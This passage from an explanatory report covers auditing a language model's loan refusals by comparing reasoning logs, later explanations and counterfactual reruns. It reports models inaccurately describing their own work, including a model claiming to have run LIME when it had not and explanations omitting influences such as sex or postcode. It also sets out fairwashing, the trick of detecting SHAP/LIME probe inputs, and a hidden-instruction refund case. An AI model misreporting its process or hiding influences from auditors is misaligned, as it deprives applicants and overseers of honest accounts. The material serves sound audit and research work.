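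Finally, Teofili and colleagues asked each model how it had produced its explanations. ChatGPT-5's replies usually gave the formula for LIME and described running it, though the model had not done so. Several replies also described its numbers as "illustrative placeholders". According to Claude's replies, it used a rule of thumb and did not run LIME in full. The Llama model's accounts varied between records. If a letter from the lender's model mentions a calculation, the auditor should ask for the software that performed it.

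The other 2026 study tested whether models can identify what would change their own answers. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had ten open models classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that their own answer would change, and then classify the edited version. The share of edits that worked rose steeply with the size of the model:

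| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this film review positive? | Llama | 4% | 89% |
| Is this film review positive? | Qwen | 12% | 87% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Llama | 20% | 89% |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Qwen | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size went with a gain of about 12 percentage points. When the models had to list the important words before editing, their edits were usually smaller and closer to the evidence that human readers had marked, but they did not reliably work better. With the largest Qwen model, the success rate on film reviews fell from 94% to 83%. An explanation can evidently become more plausible and less faithful at the same time.

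A successful edit shows that the change was enough to reverse the answer, but other changes might also have reversed it. The lender's model could extend the credit history to five years and correctly predict an approval, yet leave out the postcode, even if changing the postcode would also have led to approval.

Neither study used loan files or the newest models. The closest evidence on lending is *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025), which used loan and bankruptcy records. It compared models' accounts of how each feature affected their decisions with SHAP estimates of those effects. On average, the accounts matched those estimates only a little more than half the time. SHAP is an imperfect standard, but *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) seems right to treat a model's explanation of its credit decisions as a claim to check.

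### What a dishonest lender can choose

A lender that wants to hide the postcode's effect can start by changing the reference population. Suppose it compares the applicant with someone from the same district who has an income of €45,000 and five years of history. The gap shrinks to −80 points, of which SHAP attributes −20 to income and −60 to history. The postcode gets zero because both people share it. The lender can defend this as comparing like with like. Bordt and colleagues demonstrate the same effect with a made-up population of two groups, where changing the reference data moves almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

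The wording of an explanation can also mislead. In the original SHAP calculation, the postcode was the largest item, at −50. If the lender combines income and history under the heading "your finances", that heading gets −70 and goes at the top of the letter.

A lender who gives counterfactual explanations can choose among several true ones. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Bob refuses Alice a loan and tells her that she needed to earn €10,000 more and work two more years. She does both and gets the loan. Bob never mentions that he would also have approved her if she had been a man. Under his stated preference for explanations with fewer changes, he should have given her that explanation instead.

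The researchers then tried to catch such a provider, using census data and full access to the stated procedure. The provider secretly avoided any explanation that involved sex, relationship or marital status:

- When the provider claimed to report the *closest* alternative, an auditor who regenerated the explanations for ten people could see that some were not the closest.
- When it claimed to report the one with the *fewest changes*, the same ten people revealed nothing. Among 100 people, the auditor found eight discrepancies.

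The researchers also compared 100 pairs of runs, each averaged over 500 people. In 25 pairs, the run that avoided the sensitive features needed fewer changes than the unrestricted one, so the manipulated explanations looked better. The program they used stops at the first change that works, so chance often mattered more than the manipulation.

Our lender's task is easier than Bob's. A longer history and a new postcode each require changing only one field, so the lender can always report the history and still follow its own rule. The auditor should instead ask for *every* single-field change that reverses the decision.

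Researchers demonstrated two cruder tricks in 2019 and 2020. In *fairwashing*, the operator trains a second model that mostly reproduces the unfair model's decisions but appears fair, and presents it as the explanation. The other exploits the altered copies that LIME and SHAP rely on. These copies often look unlike any real case, so a model can detect them and treat them fairly while it discriminates against real people. A loan file that states an income of €90,000 but contains payslips for €31,000 would be easy to detect. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that this trick worked against both methods on income and reoffending data with little loss of accuracy.

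Later results have mostly favoured the attacker. According to the same survey, work from 2022 proved that fairwashing remains possible even when everyone can see the model's predictions, if the auditor relies on explanations instead of inspecting the model. Work from 2023 showed that, under certain assumptions, no efficient method can detect it in general. But defences against the 2020 trick have improved. *SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the trick and found combinations of LIME and SHAP that exposed the bias substantially better than either method alone. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) tested a new measure of explanation quality that always scored the true explanation above the false one, whereas an older measure sometimes scored the false one higher.

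### Whether explanations survive a conflict of interest

Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanations fail whenever the two sides' interests conflict. The lender chooses the method, the settings, the reference data and the model itself, and it can defend each choice, so it does not need to lie or use any of the 2019 and 2020 tricks. No uniquely correct explanation exists, so an examiner can't prove that the lender's is wrong.

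In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), legal experts who reviewed a bank's explanations thought they generally did not let people exercise their rights effectively, but saw no conflict of interest between the bank and its customers. Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren (2023) likewise argue in *Lost in Translation* that such explanations do little for due process, but they add that the explanations are very good at making people trust the system. A bank would have an obvious use for that trust, which makes it hard to accept the experts' conclusion that there is no conflict of interest.

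One technical reply to Bordt and colleagues is *ExpProof*, a proof system by Yadav and colleagues that lets the lender commit in advance to its LIME settings as well as its model. In their tests on small models, a proof took at most a minute and a half to produce and about a tenth of a second to check. Once committed, the lender can't adjust the settings to suit a particular applicant, but it can still choose settings at the start that suit it in general. To prevent that, a regulator or auditor would have to set them.

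The better reply is to ask a narrower question. Methods give different answers about how much the postcode contributed, but the question of whether the March model would have approved this file with a different postcode has one answer, or one probability if the model's answers vary. An auditor who can run that test doesn't need the lender's letter, but the applicant can't run it. Someone with one letter and no access to the model generally can't detect a false reason, which is known as the bouncer problem. A reliable answer to a question they choose is therefore very valuable to them.

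### What explanations on request are good for

A log contains answers only to questions that the lender foresaw. With an explanation produced on request, the applicant can ask in September whether the March model would have approved €8,000 instead of €12,000, or the same loan with a guarantor, even though nobody tested either in March.

Explanations on request also take no computation until someone asks for one. If a careful explanation takes 1,000 runs of the model, explaining all 50,000 refusals takes 50 million runs. If one refused applicant in a hundred asks, it takes 500,000. The lender could use compute-intensive methods for those people and would have little excuse for sending them the model's own guess. It still has to keep the March model and everyone's March inputs, because it can't know in advance who will ask.

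An explanation can also help someone contest a decision, depending on what it reveals. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates contesting a decision from *recourse*, finding out how to do better next time. Counterfactual explanations are easy to produce and understand, but the paper notes that researchers have paid much less attention to whether they give a person grounds for demanding that the lender revoke its decision. An applicant told "You would have been approved with five years of credit history" learns that they need to wait almost four years, while one told "You would have been approved at another address" has something to take to a regulator.

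## Comparing reasons given at the time with reasons given afterwards

The lender has given two accounts of the same refusal, the reasoning text from March and the letter from September. Most people would trust the March text more, just as they trust notes over memories, though notes only help if the person taking them could observe what was happening. Psychologists have spent decades testing how well people can observe their own decision-making.

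### What people can report about their own choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe laying out four pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asking 52 passers-by which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly.

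In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Learning a pair such as "ocean–moon" made students more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across all the word pairs, the share of such answers rose from 10% to 20%. The students said they chose Tide because it was the best-known brand, or because their mothers used it.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices. When asked why they chose a detergent, for example, people give a reason based on a general theory of why somebody would choose one. Nisbett and Wilson supported this by finding that outsiders who only heard the situation described tended to give the same reasons as the participants. On this view, people can report the right cause by luck, because the general theory happens to fit their case.

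All of these people answered after they had chosen. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that timing and the wording of the question explain many such failures. People can report what they are attending to, so someone who thinks aloud while multiplying 36 by 24 gives a fairly good record of the steps. Right after the task, people can still recall much of what they attended to, but later they remember less and fill the gaps by inference. A "why" question can ask about something they never paid attention to, and then they have to infer the answer no matter when they are asked. The shoppers probably couldn't have reported the effect of position even while choosing.

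A later meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, found that thinking aloud had practically no effect on how well people did a task. But asking them to explain themselves as they worked improved their performance, which means it changed the thinking it was supposed to record.

Choice-blindness experiments are the most troubling evidence for anyone who relies on later explanations. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs and asked them to pick the more attractive face in each pair. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in only 13% of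 354 such trials. Including those who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to at most 26%. In the other trials, participants usually gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One mentioned liking earrings, although the woman he had originally chosen wore none. The researchers compared these explanations with those for real choices and found no difference in how specific, emotional or certain they were.

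### Why a model is not a forgetful person

These results do not automatically apply to a language model. Forgetting is much less of a problem, because a lender that kept the March file can give the model all of it in September. But the model has no memory of making the decision. Unless the lender continues the original conversation, the model is like Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders, who heard about a situation and guessed why somebody had acted as they did.

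A chain of thought also differs somewhat from thinking aloud. People in the thinking-aloud studies did about as well in silence, whereas a model often needs the text to reach the right answer, as on the ordering questions that Cox and colleagues used. In that respect, the text is closer to a pupil's written working. Developers may also have rewarded the model for some kinds of wording and penalised it for others, and nothing closely equivalent happens to a person's private thoughts.

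An auditor can rerun a model as many times as the budget allows, with each run starting without any memory of the earlier ones. This is a large advantage over studying people, since a shopper sent back to the stockings would remember the first visit.

### Explaining before the answer or after it

Researchers use the term *explain-then-predict* for a model that reasons before it answers, as in the lender's March text, and *predict-then-explain* for one that answers first, as in the September letter.

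Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, distinguish two meanings of faithfulness. An account is *causally* faithful if the answer depended on its text, which is possible only if the text was written before the answer. It is *explanatorily* faithful if it correctly describes how the model reached the answer, whether it was written before or after.

Researchers tested 75 models from 13 families, both with the explanation before the answer and with it after. They inserted a random adjective or adverb into a question, checked whether the answer changed, and looked for the new word in the explanation. In one case, describing a building as "greyish" moved a model from 99.8% confidence in one answer to 93.8% confidence in another, and its explanation didn't mention the word. The researchers then measured the correlation between whether a word changed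 the answer and whether the explanation included it. Counting mentions alone would give a perfect score to a model that repeated the whole question. A lender could exploit such a count in the same way, by sending a letter that lists every field in the application.

Within each family, larger models had better faithfulness scores. Putting the explanation first tended to raise the models' confidence. But the headline faithfulness scores average over both orders, so the improvement with size is not evidence about how timing affects faithfulness.

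Siegel and colleagues also raise a doubt similar to Nisbett and Wilson's. If a problem has one natural solution and the model is competent, an explanation copied from human habits will often be correct, even if the model has no insight into its own workings. Most of their questions were of this kind. But if a bank's model refuses an applicant because of their postcode, a copied explanation would probably be wrong, because people expect banks to refuse for other reasons.

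A more direct comparison of the two orders comes from Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* They collected step-by-step reasoning and after-the-fact justifications from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 on yes-or-no questions. Other language models, acting as judges, then predicted each model's answer to an altered question, with and without the explanation:

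| Judge | Accuracy gain from step-by-step reasoning | Accuracy gain from later justification |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 30.2 points | 31.5 points |
| Stronger | 14.9 points | 15.6 points |

By this measure, the timing of the explanations made almost no difference. The models are old, though. The judges could also decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from explanations making them more willing to answer.

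The researchers also gave GPT-4's explanations to 28 people. The participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. One participant predicted correctly, then switched to the wrong answer after reading a persuasive but irrelevant detail in the explanation. The people and the judge models agreed on only about 60% of predictions, so the larger gains in the table are a poor guide to what a loan applicant would learn from a letter.

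### How far an explanation helps predict the next decision

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) make the largest recent case for trusting models' explanations in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They also rely on prediction, reasoning that a faithful explanation should help a reader work out what the model would do in a similar case. Hase and Potts built the same idea into a training reward.

Mayne and colleagues prefer prediction to hint tests because newer models fall for planted hints less often, which leaves those tests with less to measure. Their own test works as follows:

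1. A model decides a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its decision.
2. The researchers find a real case in the same dataset that differs in at most two features, such as age and blood pressure. (Their moral dilemmas needed a different procedure.)
3. Another model, the predictor, sees the original case, the decision and the new case. It predicts the first model's decision on the new case, once without the explanation and once with it.
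4. The first model decides the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

Their score, the *normalised simulatability gain*, measures how much of the possible improvement the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.5% of the time without the explanation and 82.05% with it. As a share of the largest possible gain, this is (0.8205 − 0.725) / (1 − 0.725), or about 35%. A gain of 100% would mean perfect prediction, 0% would mean the explanation did not help, and a negative gain would mean it made predictions worse.

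The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, income, staff turnover, bank marketing and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors. Every model had a positive gain, between 11% and 37%. Some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain | Explanations with which all five predictors were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
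| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The last column gives the percentage of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading. It ranges from about 6% to 15% across the ten models for which they list it. In one example, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it had the car swerve. The figure probably overstates the harm done by explanations, since it includes cases where all five predictors might have been wrong even without an explanation.

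The average gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but 6% for moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made predictions worse (−30.4% for Gemma 3 12B). In the income data, misleading explanations were more associated with education and occupation than with race, sex or age. The researchers attribute this more to models' difficulty in describing how they use complicated factors than to concealment of embarrassing ones. That is mildly reassuring, but these models had no particular reason to conceal anything, and a lender's model may have learned one.

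Part of the gain in accuracy has little to do with the content of the explanation. Without explanations, the predictors predicted a changed decision too often, and explanations reduced that error. The two strongest predictors gained only about 5 percentage points from explanations, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

The most interesting check replaces each model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. If models know something about their own decisions, their own explanations should be more useful. They were, for all five families:

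| Family | Gain from the model's own explanation | Gain from an outsider's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues treat the difference as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, and it is consistent enough to take seriously. But the outsiders, which had no part in the decision, achieved roughly 90% of the gain. They and Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders may both have done well because they could rely on a sensible general theory of how such decisions work. The lender's auditor needs the remaining part of the gain, which covers the cases where this model departs from what a sensible outsider would guess.

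The researchers randomly varied whether the answer or the explanation came first, and the study's headline results combine both orders, so they don't isolate the effect of explaining afterwards. The models also explained each answer in the same response, which is very different from a letter written six months later by a model that may have changed.

An appendix comes closer to comparing a reasoning log with an explanation given afterwards. For the Qwen 3 models, whose full reasoning is available, the researchers gave predictors either the reasoning text or the explanation written for the user. The explanation consistently helped predictors more, though it averaged 135 words against 722 for the reasoning. The researchers suggest this was because predictors had trouble finding the relevant parts of the longer text, and because the models had been asked to name the important features only in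 the explanation. The result therefore shows that the explanation was easier to use, but not that the reasoning contained less of the truth.

### When the final answer omits what the reasoning contained

Other evidence favours the reasoning text. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) studies models that pass each piece of text through the same layers several times before producing the next word. Extra passes let a model do more computation without writing more.

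In one task, the small Ouro model chose how a user should spend the half-hour before work. The prompt said the user liked mornings to run "on autopilot" and asked for some explanation with the answer. With the default four passes, the model chose a familiar routine and explained that it suited this preference. With six or eight passes, it chose the same routine and its reasoning still discussed the preference, but its answer gave only the letter of the option.

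The researchers picked that example by hand, and they say that such examples are neither representative nor evidence of deliberate concealment. Their scores are better evidence. They had another model read either the reasoning or the final answer and judge whether it credited the added information. A score of 100 means that it did so at least as often as the information demonstrably changed the result. For the small Ouro model:

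| Task | Text examined | 4 passes | 6 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's preference | Reasoning | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| User's preference | Final answer | 46 | 17 | 3 |
| Legal judgment | Reasoning | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Legal judgment | Final answer | 93 | 69 | 32 |

The larger Ouro model did not show this decline, and its final answers on the preference task became slightly more informative with more passes. So an auditor shouldn't assume that looping makes final answers less informative.

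The gap between reasoning and final answer was much more widespread than the decline. Wang and colleagues also tested another looped model and six ordinary ones, and in all seven the reasoning scored higher on average than the final answer. GPT-OSS 20B averaged 67 for its reasoning and 29 for its final answers. When the added information was a user's guess at the answer to a health question, the small Ouro model scored 36 for its reasoning and 1 for its final answers.

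This doesn't necessarily contradict the Qwen 3 result, because the two studies measured different things. Mayne and colleagues tested which text best helps a reader predict decisions in general, and a short statement of the main factors does that well. Wang and colleagues tested whether the text mentions one known influence, and a long record has more room for it. An auditor who suspects a particular influence, such as postcode, therefore has more to gain from the log. Most of these final answers also included only a brief explanation, so a model might have supplied what it left out if asked.

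### Explaining a decision made in several steps

A lender's model might query a credit bureau, look up a policy and calculate repayments before it decides. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of explaining such multi-step systems, known as agents. One is feature attribution, which includes the SHAP method described earlier. The other is the execution trace, a record of the agent's actions, tool calls and results. The paper's traces are closer to event logs than to reasoning logs.

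The researchers used 50 simulated airline customer-service tasks. A language model read each trace, without knowing whether the task had succeeded, and marked six kinds of fault. One fault, losing track of the current state (such as working from out-of-date booking details), appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. The researchers then trained a simple formula to predict success from the six marks and applied SHAP to it. SHAP ranked the faults by their influence on the formula's predictions, with failure to follow the user's intent first and losing track of the state second. It could not show where a particular run had gone wrong.

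That is a fair point about agents, but the comparison was uneven. SHAP was applied to the formula, not to the agent's own decisions, and the marks it used came from the traces. The paper's numbers are also slightly inconsistent. It reports 28 successes and 22 failures, but its percentages for individual faults fit 31 and 19.

For the lender, a trace could show that the bureau reported one missed payment and that the model used three in its next calculation. An explanation written in September from the application and the word "refuse" could not reveal that mistake. But the trace, like any event log, would not show whether the postcode affected the score.

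### What the auditor gains from timing

A record made in March, when the model refused the loan, cannot be influenced by the complaint or by anything the lender learned about the applicant later. If the applicant missed a payment on another loan in June and the lender's files now include it, an explanation written in September may describe a risk that nobody knew about at the time of the refusal. Courts are wary of reasons supplied later partly because such reasons can rely on convenient facts that emerged after the decision. The March record also comes from the model that made the decision, even if the lender has since replaced that model.

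A careful lender can give a later explanation much of this protection too. It can restore the March model and give it only the March inputs, leaving out the complaint and the June payment. Nobody can remove what a person has learned since. The explanation would still be new text, and the model would have no record of its first run unless the lender also supplied the log.

Even if the original model is restored to write a new explanation, only the text it wrote in March could have influenced the March decision. But that text still cited income, even though the model wrote it before the decision and had no complaint to answer.

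## Checking a log and an explanation against each other

An auditor who only compared the March text with the September letter would find only that the letter leaves out the thin credit history, which looks like ordinary brevity. But both accounts cite income, which didn't affect the refusal, and neither mentions the postcode, which did. To find these shared faults, the auditor also has to compare both accounts with what the March model does when the file changes.

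### The procedure in order

1. Fix the log. The auditor copies the March record and checks it against the outsider's commitment before asking for anything else, so that nobody can adjust it to suit the explanation.
2. Obtain an explanation from a process that cannot read the reasoning log. The lender gives the March model the March inputs and the word "refuse", but withholds the reasoning text, the complaint and the auditor's suspicions.
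3. Break both accounts into claims. Each claim names a factor, the direction in which it pushed the decision, any rule that applied and the source of the fact.
4. Compare the claims and record every divergence.
5. Write down what each account predicts would happen if a factor changed, then change the factor and rerun the decision. Do this for every factor in either account and for any other factor under suspicion.

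The lender's two accounts contain three claims:

| Account | Factor | Direction | Rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March log | Repayments as a share of income | Towards refusal | None given | None given |
| March log | Length of credit history | Towards refusal | None given | None given |
| September letter | Income for the size of the loan | Towards refusal | None given | None given |

The blank columns are useful to the auditor. "A large share of income" is hard to test until the lender says how large is too large, and the auditor can ask for that limit before running any tests. Someone also has to decide whether "repayments as a share of income" and "income for the size of the loan" are the same factor. Such matching rules are best set before anyone reads the log or the explanation, and the two are best broken down by different people.

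A lender could make this easier by having the model fill in a form before it decides. *TriEx* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with language models playing poker. Before each move, the model recorded the action it would take, its claims about the situation and the evidence for them. A rule-based checker and a second model then compared the record with the move and with facts computed from the game, such as the betting odds, and classed it as faithful, rationalised or uncertain. Most records from the opening round of betting were faithful, but later rounds, which involve more information, produced more rationalised ones. On a loan form, software could similarly check whether repayments really come to 43% of income, though even a correct figure may have had no influence on the decision.

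### Why the explanation must not come from the log

If a lender gives the March log to whatever writes the September letter, the letter will match the log whether or not the log is true.

Suppose that 60% of the lender's reasoning logs are faithful. An explanation written from the log might match it 95% of the time, whether or not the log is faithful, so a match leaves the probability that the log is faithful at 60%. Suppose instead that the explanation comes from a separate process and matches 80% of the faithful logs and 50% of the unfaithful ones. A match then raises the probability to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.20), or about 71%. These figures are invented, but they show why even independent agreement is only moderate evidence. An explanation can match an unfaithful log because two runs of the same model can both cite income, the reason banks usually give.

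In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) similarly argues that a language model deserves little credit for a persuasive explanation of a human decision if a narrator who knew only the outcome could have written one just as good. Wang suggests withholding or swapping the outcome to see whether the explanation still fits. The lender's auditor could rerun the letter-writing process with the outcome changed to approval. If the new letter describes the same income as comfortable for the loan, the original account of the refusal deserves very little weight.

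The auditor should also check that the process was separate. The event log for the letter should contain the exact text the process was given, and that text should not include the March reasoning.

### Four kinds of divergence

| Divergence | Lender case |
|---|---|
| Omission | The log cites income and credit history, and the letter cites only income. |
| Addition | The letter cites a missed payment that does not appear in the log. |
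| Contradiction | The log treats an applicant's second job as steady extra income, and the letter treats it as a sign of unstable work. |
| Changed weight | The log calls existing debts the main problem and a recent job change a minor one, and the letter puts the job change first. |

The missing credit history is our applicant's own divergence. The other cases come from other invented files.

These types closely match what practitioners already look for. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used methods such as LIME and SHAP, and 21 of them had often seen two methods disagree about the same prediction. One described a loan denial in which a bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

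Krishna and colleagues used the interviews to develop several measures, two of which can easily be used to compare a log with an explanation. *Feature agreement* is the share of the top *k* factors that the two accounts have in common. *Rank agreement* is the share that appear in the same position in both. If a log ranks debts, credit history and job tenure, and a letter ranks job tenure, debts and rent, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is zero. Nearly all the interviewees said that importance values from different methods were not comparable, so an auditor should compare the order of the reasons and ignore any percentages.

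A difference between the log and the explanation doesn't show which one is wrong, and it may not be a fault. A short letter that leaves out a minor factor, for example, can satisfy American law, which requires only the principal reasons.

### Settling the disagreement by rerunning the decision

For each factor, the auditor now knows whether the log cites it, whether the explanation cites it, and whether changing it changes the decision.

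| In the log? | In the explanation? | Does changing it change the decision? | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The evidence supports both accounts on this factor. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Both accounts are unfaithful on this factor, although they agree. |
| Yes | No | Yes | The explanation is incomplete. |
| Yes | No | No | The log is unfaithful on this factor. |
| No | Yes | Yes | The log is incomplete. |
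| No | Yes | No | The explanation is unfaithful on this factor. |
| No | No | Yes | Both accounts are incomplete. |
| No | No | No | Neither account needs correcting on this factor. |

For our applicant, both accounts are unfaithful on income, the letter is incomplete on credit history, and both accounts are incomplete on postcode. The auditor tested the postcode only because of the suspicion of discrimination, as the two accounts did not diverge on it.

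A factor with a "no" in the third column may still be a real reason for the refusal. If an applicant has two faults and either is enough for refusal, correcting only one does not change the decision. The auditor should therefore also change factors in pairs. In the eight versions of our applicant's file that the lender's model scored earlier, raising income never moved the score across the cut-off of 600, whatever the credit history and postcode were, so the claim about income fails this test too.

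The altered file also has to be consistent. If the auditor changes the postcode on the application form but leaves the old address on the payslips, the model may react to the mismatch. When Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues generated altered loan, job and university applications automatically, a quality check removed 42% of the candidate factors because the edits changed more than intended.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) automated the whole comparison. A second model lists the facts in a case and rewrites the case with one fact changed. The model under test then answers each version many times. The researchers compare the size of each fact's effect with how often the explanations cite it. In one example, GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman for a nursing job and chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose the other candidate, now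 the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never sex.

They measure an effect by how far the answers' probabilities move, adding up *p*′ log(*p*′/*p*) over the possible answers, where *p* is an answer's probability for the original case and *p*′ its probability after the change. With invented figures for our applicant:

| Change | Refusals before | Refusals after | Effect | Accounts citing the factor |
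|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income raised to €45,000 | 90% | 90% | 0 | 95% |
| Credit history of five years | 90% | 30% | 1.03 | 90% |
| Postcode across town | 90% | 20% | 1.36 | 0% |

For the postcode, the effect is 0.2 log(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.1), or 1.36. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the last two columns, which is −0.72 here. Accounts that cited factors in proportion to their effects would score 1. A correlation across three factors is very unreliable, so Matton and colleagues pool information from many cases. The individual rows are more useful to an auditor because they show what the accounts leave out.

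### Matched applicants

Some faults are easier to see across many files. Suppose the auditor runs each of 1,000 applications twice, once with a postcode in a poor district and once with a postcode across town. The decision is the same in 920 cases. In 60 the model approves only the across-town version, and in 20 it approves only the poor-district version. If postcode had no effect, chance would produce about as many changes in each direction. McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs that differ, gives (60 − 20)² / (60 + 20) = 20. Chance would produce a value that high less than once in 100,000 audits.

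Arcuschin and colleagues used this test on seven models. They reported a factor as a hidden influence if it had a significant effect and the model cited it as a justification in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants with a minority religion 3.7 percentage points more often, and cited religion in 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. The search also found factors that few auditors would think to test. Two models approved applications with a formal tone more often, by 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points, without giving tone as a reason.

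Comparing decisions alone can miss cases where the reasons change but the decision does not. Our lender might refuse an applicant at either address but cite credit history for one and income for the other. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tests for this in mortgage lending. It uses matched pairs based on real American applications, varies possible proxies for race, and records changes in both the models' decisions and their reasons for denial. It also compares those reasons with the ones real lenders gave. With two versions of each pair, four prompts and four models, the design required 267,936 evaluations.

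### Reversed questions

An auditor can also ask a model to compare two applicants, then swap them and ask again. If the model answers "no" when asked whether applicant A is a better risk than applicant B, it should answer "yes" when asked whether B is a better risk than A, unless the two are equal.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, asked 15 models 4,834 such pairs of questions about places, films, books and the like, with ten answers to each question. They flagged a pair as unfaithful if:

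- accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points,
- the model leaned towards "yes" or "no" by at least 5 points across all questions of that kind, and
- the question it got wrong more often was one where the right answer went against that lean.

The share of flagged pairs ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini. Each chain of thought in a pair could look sensible by itself. When asked whether a river in India is south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered "no". When asked the reverse, it often argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and answered "no" again. In other cases, models changed the facts between answers, such as the release date of a film.

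When the researchers took many more answers from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs were still flagged, so some of the original flags were due to chance. They also accept that a question's wording may affect which facts a model recalls, and that this could look like rationalisation. That objection is weaker for loans, because the facts are in the file and the auditor can check whether the model misquotes them.

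### Testing the factors that the reasoning called decisive

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat all of these as tests of consistency between related inputs. Some changes to an input, such as a new postcode, should not affect the answer, while others, such as reversing a question, should change it in a known way. The paper extends the idea to a model's own reasoning. The tester finds the factors described as decisive in the chain of thought, builds a counterfactual input that changes them, and checks whether the model behaves as its reasoning implied. The score is 0 if the reasoning explains the difference between the two cases and −1 if it does not.

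For the March text, the auditor would build two files. The first raises income from €31,000 to €45,000, which cuts repayments as a share of income by almost a third. The text implies that this should make approval much more likely, but the model still refuses, so the score is −1. The second lengthens the credit history. This should also help, and the model approves, so the score is 0.

Pres and colleagues offer this as a definition and report no experiment with it. It is weak for our audit because it changes only the factors the reasoning names. A model that never mentions postcodes could decide by postcode and still get a perfect score, so the auditor also needs to compare matched applicants.

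The auditor should also record what a reader would predict without seeing the reasoning. Hase and Potts call reasoning actively harmful when a reader would predict the new answer correctly from the original answer alone but predicts it incorrectly after reading the reasoning. The lender's letter could easily mislead someone in this way if they were about to ask for a pay rise.

### Replaying a decision made in several steps

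If the lender's model queries the credit bureau, looks up a policy and then decides, the auditor may want to know which step caused the refusal. Often an earlier step is responsible, even though the last one is the obvious candidate. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that reads a message with hidden instructions, decides to issue a refund and then issues it. The step that issued the refund only carried out the earlier decision. Another language model can read the record and try to identify the step responsible, but Shah reports that the best such judge picked the right step only about 14% of the time on a standard benchmark.

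In Shah's method, the auditor returns to one step, has the model choose again from exactly the same information, and lets the rest of the run continue. The auditor repeats this many times and compares the outcomes with the original. The auditor can also force a particular action, replace a tool's output, edit what the model has seen, or swap in another model from that point on. Editing is the most useful of these for testing the postcode, because the postcode is an input and not a step. If the auditor changes the postcode only in the text that reaches the policy lookup, and the refusal disappears, the postcode probably led to the refusal by bringing up a stricter policy.

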